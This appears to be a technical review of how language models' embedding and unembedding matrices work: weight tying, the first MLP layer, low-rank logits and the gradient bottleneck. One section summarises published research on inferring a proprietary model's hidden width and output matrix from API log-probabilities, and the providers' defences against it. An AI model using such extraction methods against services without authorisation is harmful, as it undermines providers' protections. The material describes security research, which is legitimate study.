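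The last row shows that the layers are still needed. The direct path W_U W_E alone is a poor bigram table in these three models, but in two of them, adding a suitable linear map between the two matrices is enough to make it a good one.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, also showed how much the embeddings and unembedding can contribute by training only these and freezing all the layers at their random starting values. On simple children's stories, a two-layer model of width 512 wrote largely grammatical text. Fully trained models reached a loss of 1.35, while this one reached 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model only 32 dimensions wide. The embeddings and unembedding can therefore adapt to random layers, but this is much less efficient than training the layers too.

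Masks cannot extract everything from random weights. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), a mask over a random model did much worse than a small trained network at parsing sentences and recognizing names. Bigram prediction is easier because it needs only the current token.

The random-layer test does not show that 1.4 million random weights could do what 1.4 million trained ones do in Pythia 1B, because without a penalty the mask typically keeps about half of all the weights. Repeating the search with random layers, trained embeddings and a large λ would settle this.

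For now, the ablation is better evidence than the existence of the subnetworks. *Break It Down* (2023) used the same kind of mask to study grammar and vision tasks, and again found working subnetworks in random networks. But deleting these subnetworks did not selectively remove the ability in question, whereas in trained networks it often did.

Chang and Bergen do not claim that complete models make hidden bigram predictions in their early layers. The logit lens may miss such predictions. A tuned lens may introduce them, since a linear map alone can turn raw embeddings into fairly accurate bigram predictions.

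### Two descriptions of MLP0

The evidence for effective embeddings suggests that MLP0 gives later layers a better representation of the current token, while the results above suggest that it makes a first guess at the next token. These descriptions are compatible because a bigram guess depends only on the current token, so any vector that identifies that token contains all the information needed to make the guess.

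nostalgebraist considered the reverse possibility, that the model remembers "plasma" as the kind of word that comes after "plasma". This could work for a token with distinctive successors, but it would be a poor way to remember names. Much the same words follow "Mary" and "John", yet GPT-2 small's name-copying heads need to tell them apart. MLP0 can't supply only a next-token guess if those heads rely on it for the name.

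One vector can both predict the next token and identify the current one if different components read different directions. Suppose MLP0 writes (3, 1) for "Mr" and (3, −1) for "Mrs", and the unembedding vector of "Smith" is (1, 0). "Smith" then gets a logit of 3 after either title. A later head that reads only the second coordinate gets 1 for "Mr" and −1 for "Mrs", so it can still distinguish them.

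In a real model the separation is probably less clean. Only about 12 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding, so most of what MLP0 writes to identify a token will also change some logits. This may be why some early logit-lens predictions are nonsense, such as "Garland": the lens would be decoding part of what identifies the current token as if it were a next-token guess. Later layers can correct such side effects before the output.

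The evidence for the naming role comes mainly from GPT-2 small. Experiments on the guessing role show that weights concentrated in MLP0 can produce bigram predictions in isolation, and that the first layer brings the residual stream closer to its final form. These results suggest that MLP0 does both jobs at once in the complete model, using partly separate directions, but they do not show it directly.

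Two ablations could test it. The first would remove MLP0's output from the final sum but leave it in the input to every later layer. If predictions got worse, especially for common bigrams, that would mean the direct guess matters. The second would keep the output in the final sum but hide it from the later layers. Failures at copying names would point to the naming role, although later layers might also use the guess as an input.

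## What training does to a shared matrix

The embedding matrix supplies the first layer's input, and in a tied model it must also produce good logits. Lopardo and colleagues argue that the output role largely determines what a tied matrix learns, and that the early layers work less well as a result. Their evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second.

### Comparing one shared matrix with two separate ones

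Lopardo and colleagues paired each tied model with a similar untied one to compare the shared matrix with separate input and output matrices. The closest pair is the February 2024 (tied) and July 2024 (untied) versions of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The other pairs are GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied), and Qwen3-4B (tied) with Qwen3-8B (untied).

Vectors from two models are not directly comparable, because each training run produces its own coordinates. Suppose one matrix holds (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B, while another holds (0, 1) for A and (−1, 0) for B. The second matrix is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so each token's two vectors have a cosine similarity of zero. If the matrices come from different models, we can't conclude anything from this zero, because we could rotate a model's whole residual stream, adjust the weights that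 read from it and write to it, and get the same predictions, apart from some details of normalization.

If the two matrices are the embedding and unembedding of one model, the zero is informative, because both refer to the same residual stream. The turn now changes what the model predicts, since after token B the direct path would give A a logit of 1 and B a logit of 0.

Without any alignment, the tied OLMo matrix had an average similarity of 0.014 with the untied output matrix and 0.001 with the untied input matrix. These two numbers are uninformative because they compare unaligned matrices from different models. The untied model's own input and output matrices had a similarity of 0.012, which indicates that its direct path hardly favours repeating the current token.

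To compare different models, Lopardo and colleagues looked for the rotation that best aligns two matrices, then for the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew. After each alignment they averaged the cosine similarity over all tokens. They also used a measure that needs no alignment and so works for the two Qwen3 models, which differ in width. For this measure, they found each token's ten nearest neighbours in each matrix and calculated the share that appears in both lists.

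| Models | Measure | Tied and untied output | Tied and untied input | Untied input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Rotation | 0.669 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| OLMo-1B | Linear map | 0.719 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| OLMo-1B | Shared neighbours | 0.733 | 0.496 | 0.455 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Rotation | 0.507 | 0.376 | 0.456 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Linear map | 0.637 | 0.507 | 0.518 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Shared neighbours | 0.408 | 0.372 | 0.611 |
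| Qwen3 | Shared neighbours | 0.710 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

The tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix in every row. The difference is smallest for the neighbours in GPT-Neo and Pythia, where Pythia's two matrices resemble each other more than either resembles GPT-Neo's. (The paper's text gives 0.440 for the linear match between Pythia's own matrices, but its table gives 0.518.)

Press and Wolf found the same preference in LSTMs ten years earlier. No one seems to have replicated the transformer comparison yet. Shravan cites it but doesn't repeat it. Shravan does report that a word's nearest neighbours among the input embeddings are mostly its own variants with a capital letter, a leading space or punctuation. This held in six models, some tied and some untied, so it doesn't depend on tying.

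### Leftover randomness in the input matrix

The two OLMo versions differ in more than tying. According to AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), the untied version used an improved dataset and staged training, and has a context length of 4,096 tokens. But both untied matrices come from this one model, so the different data should lower the tied matrix's similarity to both. It doesn't obviously explain why the tied matrix is more similar to the output matrix than to the input matrix.

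A more serious problem is that the input matrix keeps more of its random starting values. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine similarity between the untied OLMo-1B's vectors and their starting values was 0.87 for the input matrix and 0.56 for the output matrix. These random parts differ between training runs, and no rotation can align them for the whole vocabulary. A tied matrix that combined both roles equally could therefore match the output matrix better just because the output matrix contains less noise.

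This probably matters less late in training. By the end of Pythia-1B's training, similarity to the starting values had fallen to 0.21 for the output matrix and 0.32 for the input matrix. Aligning the input matrices of two untied runs would still be a useful control. If those matrices matched at only about 0.5, the tied OLMo matrix's 0.525 would be as high as we could expect from any matrix.

Alignment can also create some similarity from nothing, because a rotation of 2,048 dimensions has about two million adjustable numbers. For two unrelated random matrices, the average similarity after alignment is roughly

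0.85 √(d/V) with the best rotation, and √(d/V) with the best linear map

For OLMo-1B, which has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, this gives 0.17 and 0.20. OLMo's final similarities in the table are far above these values, but some from early in training are not.

### Larger gradients from the output

Each vector in a tied matrix receives two gradients, one for each role. For token v at one position of the text, they add up to

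(p(v) − c_v) y + g_v

The first term is the output gradient from Press and Wolf's argument for tying. The second, g_v, passes back through all the layers to the token's vector, and is zero unless v occurs in the input so far.

Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the shared matrix's input and output gradients separately at each of the first 1,000 steps. The output gradients made up about 70% of the total, measured by norm. They propose that this imbalance makes the shared matrix develop mainly as an output matrix.

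Vector lengths, which can be compared without aligning the matrices, also suggest that the tied matrix resembles the untied output matrix more than the input matrix. After 10,000 steps, nearly all the untied model's input vectors had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, regardless of token frequency. In both the untied output matrix and the tied matrix, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell for the most common tokens.

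However, the 70% figure is only a rough measure of influence. Small gradients that keep pointing in the same direction can move a vector further than large ones that cancel over time. OLMo also trains with a variant of Adam, which rescales the combined gradient of each weight.

### Does changing the balance change the matrix?

Lopardo and colleagues tested their explanation by multiplying the input gradients by 5 before adding them to the output gradients. They trained one model with this change and one without it, each for 10,000 steps (20 billion tokens), and aligned both with the untied OLMo-1B at the same step.

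| Tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both numbers moved slightly in the predicted direction. With only one run of each kind, we don't know how much they would vary between random seeds.

The size of the shift is also a problem for the explanation. If the two gradients kept their original sizes, multiplying the input part by 5 would raise its share from 30% to about 68%, almost exactly reversing the imbalance. Yet the matrix still matched the output matrix much better than the input matrix, so the relative size of the gradients may be only part of the cause.

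Another part of the explanation could be that the input and output gradients reach different numbers of tokens. Multiplying the input gradient by 5 does nothing for a token absent from the current batch, because its input gradient is zero. The similarity scores are averaged with equal weight for every token, so a large change among common tokens could change the average only slightly.

An earlier check, at step 1,000, adds little because the tied matrix barely matched the untied input matrix at that stage. Their similarity was 0.172 with ordinary gradients and 0.173 with input gradients multiplied by 2 or by 10, about what random matrices give after the best rotation. Similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.197 to 0.190 with tenfold scaling and did not change with twofold scaling.

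The fivefold scaling did not consistently improve performance either. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 35.7 to 36.6. Accuracy fell from 57.6% to 54.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but rose from 25.6% to 27.8% on OpenBookQA, which asks science questions. Lopardo and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off, where a matrix better suited to the input must be less suited to the output. That is plausible for a single matrix, but the experiment changed the matrix too little to measure the trade-off.

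### The first-layer penalty

Lopardo and colleagues then asked whether an output-like matrix makes the early layers less effective. They trained tuned lenses for the same number of steps on both models of each pair, and measured the KL divergence between each lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. For lenses applied directly to the OLMo embeddings, the divergence was 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed gradually over the following layers. They call this a "first layer penalty", and conclude that the first layer of a tied model contributes less effectively to the residual stream.

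The gaps in the other pairs were larger but harder to trust. At the input, the divergence was about 17 bits for GPT-Neo against 7 for Pythia, and 25 for Qwen3-4B against 12 for Qwen3-8B. A uniform guess over the whole vocabulary is at most 15.6 bits from the final prediction in GPT-Neo, and at most about 17.2 bits in Qwen3. The lenses for the two tied models, GPT-Neo and Qwen3-4B, therefore did worse than a uniform guess, which suggests that the lenses needed more training.

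Tying could itself slow down this training. Belrose and colleagues start each lens as the identity map, so its initial predictions match the logit lens's. In a tied model, the lens at the input therefore starts by confidently predicting that the current token will repeat. If Lopardo and colleagues started their lenses in the same way, those for tied models had to change more in the same number of steps. GPT-Neo is also unusual because Belrose and colleagues kept its last layer in place when they trained its lenses, but left out the last layer for Pythia and GPT-2.

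The OLMo gap avoids the first of these problems, since both values are below 15.6 bits. But the reading at the input comes before the first layer, so it measures how well a linear map can turn the current token's embedding into the model's final prediction, not what the first layer contributes. An embedding can be useful to the layers without being easy to convert this way.

The tied embedding might be harder to convert because a token's unembedding vector reflects which words come before the token, while predicting the next token requires information about which words come after it. A mainly output-like matrix may hold less of that information in a form that a linear map can use. However, a linear map between GPT-2's tied embedding and unembedding matrices matched bigram surprisals about as well as one in the untied Pythia 1B, so tying does not always have this effect.

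Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may compensate for the higher divergence, but they still recommend untying whenever the parameter budget allows. In controlled comparisons of small models, untying did not lower the loss, so the evidence does not support this advice for models of that size.

### Giving the two roles different vectors

A design called pseudo-inverse tying lets the input and output vectors differ without a second full table. In *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026), both matrices come from a shared V by d matrix Z and an invertible, symmetric d by d matrix T:

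W_E = T⁻¹ Zᵀ and W_U = Z T

Each token's unembedding vector is then T² times its embedding vector, so the vectors that the layers receive can differ from those that score the output. If the columns of Z are perpendicular and have length 1, W_E W_U is the d by d identity matrix.

The direct path, however, is

W_U W_E = Z T T⁻¹ Zᵀ = Z Zᵀ

The matrix T cancels, leaving a symmetric, positive semidefinite table like the one in an ordinary tied model. Ignoring normalization, the direct path still cannot favour one direction around a cycle of tokens, and it still pushes towards repetition.

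### Is MLP0 repairing a tied embedding?

If a tied matrix is mainly an output matrix, the early layers must build a better input representation from it. For example, they would have to separate "a" from "an", whose unembedding vectors should be similar. This fits the evidence from GPT-2 small, whose later layers predicted text just as well after researchers deleted the original embeddings from the residual stream. But Lopardo and colleagues did not include GPT-2 in their comparison.

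Shravan offers a hint from two versions of a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design. In the version with tied embeddings, the first layer regrouped tokens less by word form and more by the contexts they share. The other version computed its input vectors from each token's bytes and had a separate output matrix. Its tokens kept largely the same neighbours through the early layers, and its validation loss was 0.083 lower, averaged over three seeds. However, the versions differ both in tying and in how they represent spelling, so either difference could explain the results.

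Untied models also rely heavily on their first layer. Bigram subnetworks are concentrated in MLP0 in Pythia as well as in GPT-2. Chang and Bergen also found that the way residual stream dimensions vary together in Pythia 1B's embeddings is unlike the pattern in any later layer. Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer of Pythia 6.9B was crucial. They point out that the first layer is also exceptionally important in residual networks for images, which have no token embeddings.

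Methods for studying attention heads give similarly mixed evidence. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes passing token embeddings through the first MLP before analysing what a head does with them. The researchers did this for GPT-2 and several untied models, including Pythia, but got better results without it for Llama 3.1 70B. An effective embedding therefore seems useful in some untied models but not all.

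Tying is thus unlikely to be the main reason MLP0 matters, although it may add to what MLP0 does. Repeating the GPT-2 deletion test on tied and untied models trained on the same data would show how much it adds.

### Analyses that need care in tied models

A strong diagonal in a QK table does not show whether the head matches the current token or a predicted one. To tell these cases apart, we need to compare two kinds of query, as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7.

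**Copying scores.** Suppose a head's W_OV is the identity matrix, so the head passes on what it reads unchanged. In a tied model, its table W_U W_OV W_E is W_Eᵀ W_E, which has a positive diagonal, so the head appears to copy tokens to the output. In an untied model with nearly perpendicular input and output vectors, the same head would have a diagonal close to zero. A positive diagonal in a tied model may therefore come from a head that only moves information for later layers to use. Ablating the head's direct path to the logits would show whether the head directly affects the prediction.

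At layer 0, the logit lens mostly returns the current token, so it is a poor baseline for judging what the first layer adds. A fixed prediction based on overall token frequencies is a better baseline. A tuned lens that does worse than this baseline needs more training before we can compare it with another model's.

When an early neuron in a tied model writes against a token's vector, it both lowers the token's logit and erases the token's embedding from the residual stream. To see which effect matters, we can remove the neuron's output only from the final sum, and then only from the inputs of later layers.

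*Representational Capacity* warns that tied embeddings may not be representative of the rest of the residual stream. The angles between these embeddings also reflect the matrix's use in computing the output logits.

### Analyses that need care in untied models

In an untied model, we must choose which matrix to translate a component's weights with. W_E is the natural choice to see what a first-layer component reads about the current token, and W_U to see what a late component does to the prediction. Neither is clearly right for the layers in between, so it is worth trying both and testing the results on real text.

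The logit lens can also miss the current token in an untied model. If a token's embedding vector is nearly perpendicular to its unembedding vector, the token may have a low logit at layer 0 even though the stream contains only its embedding. To check whether a later layer still holds the token, we should compare the stream with W_E or train a classifier to recover the token.

Rare tokens need separate treatment, because their input vectors may still be close to their random starting values or may have shrunk through weight decay. An average over the vocabulary gives these vectors as much weight as the vectors of common tokens. Reporting results by token frequency would show whether a weak pattern in W_E reflects how the model uses its inputs or just comes from vectors that training has hardly changed.

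## What the low rank of the logits reveals and what it costs in training

Every logit vector a model produces is a weighted sum of the d columns of W_U. Anyone who sees enough of these vectors can therefore work out d, even if the developer keeps it secret. In training, the gradient passes back through W_U from V logits to the d numbers the layers produce, and researchers disagree about whether this compression slows learning.

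### Measuring a hidden width from outside

In a model of width 2, the first two logit vectors will usually be linearly independent, but every later one must be a weighted sum of them, whatever the prompts. In a model of width d, the number of independent vectors stops growing at d. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this limit to measure the width of models that outsiders could reach only through a paid interface.

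Such interfaces give log-probabilities, if anything, and not logits. The two differ by a number that is the same for every token in a context, so subtracting the average removes the difference:

log p(v) − average of log p = logit(v) − average of the logits

The centred vectors again lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Rounding errors keep the surplus singular values from being exactly zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. They tested the method on open models, then on OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

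| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Llama 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,536 |

The method is clearly wrong only for GPT-2 small. It counts only the dimensions that noticeably affect the logits, so it leaves out the effective null space that Stolfo and colleagues found in this model.

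Carlini and colleagues also measured the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed the results but asked them not to publish the numbers. Finlayson and colleagues independently found that the singular values of another version's outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty responses can only add dimensions. About 500 faulty responses among their nearly 6,000 would explain the gap. The guess is reasonable but depends heavily on convention, and the width of OpenAI's babbage-002 is not a power of two.

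The logits also reveal W_U, but only up to an unknown invertible matrix A, as in Park and colleagues' argument about cosine similarity. We therefore learn which space the logits occupy, but not the lengths of the unembedding vectors or the angles between them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes how to reduce this ambiguity. Final normalization places every y on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid whose shape determines A up to a rotation. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) considers models with a narrow nonlinear layer near the end. The final vectors of such a model can span many dimensions while having only a few degrees of freedom, and the logits can reveal that smaller number too.

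Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that knowing W_U has no obvious practical use for an attacker, but OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues would have preferred providers to leave this access open, because the space of possible logits also works as a signature. In their test, an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia 70M fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. A change in the space means that W_U has changed, while a change in the logits alone probably means that the provider has changed a hidden prompt or the layers.

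This kind of audit fails if the provider disguises the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 small look 1,024 dimensions wide, without materially changing its predictions, by appending random numbers to the final vector and extra columns to W_U. A mixture of softmaxes would also defeat the measurement, since its log-probabilities need not lie in a d-dimensional space.

### Low rank over whole continuations

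Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low rank beyond the next token. They defined an extended logit matrix with one row for each history h (the beginning of a text) and one column for each pair of a future f (a stretch of text that follows the history) and a token z. The entry is the centred logit of z after both:

L(h; f, z) = log P(z | h f) − average of log P(z′ | h f) over all tokens z′

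When the only future is empty, the matrix is a table of next-token logits with rank at most d. Each additional future adds a block of V columns. The size of W_U limits each block to rank d, but the whole matrix can have a higher rank.

A model of width 1 is enough to show this. Take two histories and two futures, and suppose the final value y is 1 when the first future follows the first history or the second follows the second, and 0 otherwise. Each block then has rank 1. But one row is nonzero only in the first block and the other only in the second, so the whole matrix has rank 2. With 1,000 histories and 1,000 futures, the same pattern gives a matrix of rank 1,000, and the model's width is still 1.

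Real language models turn out to be far more regular than they have to be. Golowich and colleagues used up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures cut from Wikipedia articles and other text, and kept the columns for the 50 likeliest tokens after each future. In OLMo, Llama and Gemma models, and in the non-transformer Mamba, the singular values roughly followed a power law:

σ_i ≈ C i^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.536 for OLMo-7B and slightly above one half for most of the other models. One half is a threshold because the squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. When α is above one half, the sum of i^(−2α) stays finite however many terms it has, so a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy for a matrix of any size. The rank needed for that accuracy grows in proportion to the size of the matrix when α is below one half.

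OLMo-7B is so close to the threshold that this guarantee means little by itself. The relative error falls as r^(1/2 − α), or r^(−0.036), so halving it would take a rank about 200 million times higher. Golowich and colleagues also note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. Their other measure is more persuasive. They converted a low-rank approximation back into next-token predictions and computed the KL divergence of those predictions from the model's own. This divergence also fell as a power law for ranks from 5 to 500, and the fit changed little when they used a matrix with a sixteenth as many entries. The comparison covers only the 50 selected tokens for each future.

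Training creates this structure. In an untrained OLMo-1B, α was about 0.374, below the threshold. Early in training, the KL divergence from a low-rank approximation fell sharply, then rose slowly towards its final value. Golowich and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but a possible one is the order in which models learn. If a model predicts from the latest token alone, its predictions after a non-empty future do not depend on the history, so all rows of the matrix are the same and it has rank 1. Language models pass through a similar stage when their predictions approach bigram statistics, and the rank should rise again as they learn to use earlier context.

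If the rank were exactly low, a much simpler model could replace the transformer. Golowich and colleagues proved that all the extended matrices of a model have rank at most d if and only if a recurrent network with a state of d numbers can reproduce the model. The network multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the latest token and the position, then reads the logits from the state with a linear map. Real models meet the rank condition only approximately, and the proof does not cover that case. Golowich and colleagues also used the linear relations between rows to approximate a model's response to one prompt by combining its outputs on unrelated prompts.

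### How much of the error reaches the layers

During training, the error at one position is the vector g = p − c, where p holds the predicted probabilities and c has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The vector g has V entries, but the layers receive only W_Uᵀ g, which has d entries. Godey and Artzi call this compression a gradient bottleneck and argue that it makes training much less efficient.

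Suppose a model has width 1 and unembedding values of 1 for token A, −1 for B and 0 for C. If each token has a probability of one third and A is correct, g is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), so training should raise the logit of A and lower the other two. The layers can change only y, which moves A and B by equal amounts in opposite directions and leaves C where it is, so they can act only on the part (−1/2, 1/2, 0). Acting on the remainder, (−1/6, −1/6, 1/3), would require lowering C relative to both A and B, which no value of y can do because C's logit always lies halfway between the other two.

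With real vocabularies, the errors point in nearly all V directions. Godey and Artzi prove this by choosing contexts that each have one observed continuation, with a different token for each. In each context's error, only the entry for its own continuation is negative, and the entries sum to zero. If the continuations cover the whole vocabulary, the matrix of errors has rank V − 1. But one training step can change the logits only through W_U and the vectors y, and to first order each of these changes has rank at most d, so the step cannot match the errors exactly.

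Godey and Artzi measured how much of g is lost in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. Between 95% and 99% of the norm of g lay in directions that W_Uᵀ maps to zero. The remaining part had between 14% and 31% of the norm of g, because the squared norms of the two parts add up to the squared norm of g. These percentages fit the cosine similarities they report between g and the part that gets through, which are mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

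The shape of the matrix accounts for almost all of this loss. A random projection from V to d dimensions keeps about √(d/V) of a vector's length, so it loses 99.2% of the norm in GPT-2 small and 96.8% in Llama 3.1 70B. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, by the same two researchers, confirms that trained output layers lose about as much as random matrices.

A projection onto better-chosen directions could preserve more of the gradient. In Pythia 1B, fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of it, although an almost exact reconstruction needed up to 30,000. But W_U cannot specialize in preserving the gradient, because its columns also determine which predictions the model can make.

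### Lost norm and lost information

W_Uᵀ g is the exact gradient of the loss with respect to y. The part of g that disappears in this product describes logit changes that no change in y could produce with the current W_U, so its size does not show how much the layers could have learned from it. Godey and Artzi try to address this by comparing two ways to change the logits by the same total amount. Moving the logits directly along g lowered the loss orders of magnitude more efficiently than moving them in the direction available through y. However, freely chosen logit changes can lower the loss by raising the logit of the correct next token at every position in the batch, which does not show whether predictions on other text would improve.

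The whole of g trains W_U, including the part that doesn't reach the layers, because each unembedding vector w_v has the gradient (p(v) − c_v) y, as in Press and Wolf's argument for tying. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, removed that part from the updates to W_U in a byte-level model of width 32 and left the layers' gradient intact. The loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

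The best evidence that the bottleneck does harm comes from models in which the rank of W_U is restricted. Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens, all with six layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152. They built W_U as a product of two matrices, which caps its rank at a chosen value and leaves the layers unchanged. For six of the models, the table gives the average accuracy on six tests and the perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

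| Rank of W_U | Average score | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 | 407 |
| 128 | 46.3 | 73 |
| 512 | 49.2 | 43 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 | 37.3 |

The model with rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with rank 32 after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster. Most of the benefit came at ranks well below full rank, and raising the rank from 1,024 to 4,096 added only 0.4 points.

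Restricting the rank of W_U also restricts the predictions a model can express, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects. Godey and Artzi point out that two dimensions are enough to give the top token any probability. But training loss also depends on the rest of the distribution, and a model with rank 32 may be close to the lowest loss it can reach.

Murugan separated the effects by restricting only the backward path. The model computes its logits with the full W_U and updates W_U normally, but the layers receive a gradient passed through the best rank-r approximation of W_U, rescaled to its normal size. The table compares the resulting increase in loss, averaged over five seeds, with the increase from restricting W_U itself.

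| Model | Rank kept | Only the gradient restricted | W_U itself restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword model, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |
| Byte-level model, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Byte-level model, width 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Byte-level model, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |

Restricting W_U did more damage in every case, so a good part of the harm in Godey and Artzi's experiment probably came from limits on what the model could express. But the gradient's share of the damage grows from a third in the top row to about two thirds in the bottom one, and a rank of 32 in a model of width 4,096 is a far more severe cut than any of these. The middle column may still overstate how much the backward path harms a model with a low-rank W_U, because such a model receives the true gradient of its loss, while Murugan's restricted gradient is no longer the true one.

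These models are also tiny. The subword model has 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Godey and Artzi's models, and was trained on 1.2 million tokens. More importantly, the intervention removes directions that normally reach the layers, so it cannot show whether training would improve if the layers also received the directions that are always missing.

Attempts to restore the parts of the gradient lost in passing back through W_U have failed so far. Godey and Artzi tried pushing W_U towards orthogonality, penalising misalignment with the full gradient, and sending the error back through a separate matrix, but all three slowed training. Murugan tried other methods, including extra connections to earlier layers, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate.

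### A language that repeats one symbol

Godey and Artzi also designed a task in which limits on what a model can express should not matter. In their artificial language, SpamLang, each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated throughout. A transformer of width 2 could in principle predict these sequences almost perfectly for any vocabulary size. But when they trained models of width 576 on 41 million tokens, learning became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. At the largest size, the models did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried, with or without tied embeddings.

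They note that even then each symbol occurs about 300 times. Murugan objects that these are not 300 separate examples, because all 64 positions in a sequence have the same symbol, so each symbol appears in only about five sequences. To show the effect, Murugan trained a simple model with no attention to map each symbol to another fixed symbol, using 128 training positions per symbol. With 128 separate draws the model got every symbol right, but with two draws repeated 64 times it got only 27% right.

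That control is harder than SpamLang in one respect, because a model must learn a random mapping symbol by symbol, whereas "repeat the last symbol" is a single rule that it could apply to symbols it has rarely seen. An ordinary transformer may still have to learn much of this rule symbol by symbol, because each symbol's unembedding vector must come to match what the layers write for that symbol. Scarce examples and a compressed gradient could both slow this learning, so we can't tell from SpamLang which one is responsible.

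Murugan also enlarged the vocabulary of a byte-level model from 256 to 4,096 by adding outputs that are never correct. The loss barely changed (2.259 and 2.264). This is weak evidence against a bottleneck, because the model can quickly learn to give the added outputs almost no probability, and they then contribute almost nothing to g.

### A second output that copies from the text

*Copy-Paste Language Models* describes a way to solve SpamLang at every vocabulary size tested, up to about 512,000 symbols, where an ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy. The design adds a second output that points to earlier positions in the text. It compares the final vector with those at earlier positions, much as an attention head does, and a softmax turns the scores into weights a_j that sum to 1. The prediction is then

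p(v) = (1 − λ) p_LM(v) + λ × (sum of a_j over the positions j that hold token v)

Here p_LM is the ordinary prediction through W_U, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes at each position. For the 1,000th token of a text, the copying output chooses among about 1,000 positions rather than all V tokens, so its gradient passes through a much less lopsided matrix. In a 135-million-parameter model, the copying output kept up to 85% of the gradient norm at early positions, while W_U kept less than 1%.

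The design also helps on ordinary text, where about 60% of tokens have already appeared within a context of 4,000 tokens. At 1.7 billion parameters, a model with the copying output and full attention reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster. A model whose attention covers only the last 256 tokens did so twice as fast, but in that model the copying output also provides access to text that the layers cannot attend to. With the copying output, the layers formed 4 induction heads, as measured on short repeated sequences, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

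Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to the extra gradient path and offer two tests. When they stopped gradients from flowing from the copying output into the layers, most of the benefit disappeared. Their explanation predicts this, but almost any new output would work less well if the layers could not be trained to support it. They also trained byte-level models, whose width exceeds their vocabulary of 257, and the copying output brought no improvement. This is a better test because these models have no bottleneck, but it isn't decisive, since copying a single byte may also be less useful than copying a word.

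### Output layers with a higher rank

Other designs raise the rank of the predictions without adding a shortcut for copying. Luo and colleagues compared several of them in a 142-million-parameter transformer. Sigsoftmax multiplies each exponential in the softmax by the sigmoid of its logit, and another design mixes the predictions of two tied tables. These designs do not remove the gradient bottleneck, because the gradient with respect to y has d entries whatever function turns y into probabilities.

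| Output layer | Parameters | Change in loss | Training speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 142M | – | 614,000 |
| Mixture of 2 softmaxes | 144M | +0.017 | 451,000 |
| Sigsoftmax | 142M | −0.008 | 606,000 |
| Mixture of 2 sigsoftmaxes | 144M | −0.009 | 428,000 |
| onóna | 181M | −0.020 | 422,000 |

The mixture of softmaxes, which had clearly helped LSTMs, raised the loss here. The gains from the two sigsoftmax versions are about as large as the difference between two random seeds. Onóna's gain is larger, but it reduces training speed by about 30%.

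That gain also shrinks in bigger models. In Luo and colleagues' main comparison, onóna lowered the loss of a standard transformer by 0.029 at 142 million parameters, 0.007 at 330 million and 0.009 at 1 billion. In a 1-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, onóna raised the loss by 0.027. Each result comes from a single run. We would expect the gain to shrink if wider models need extra rank less.

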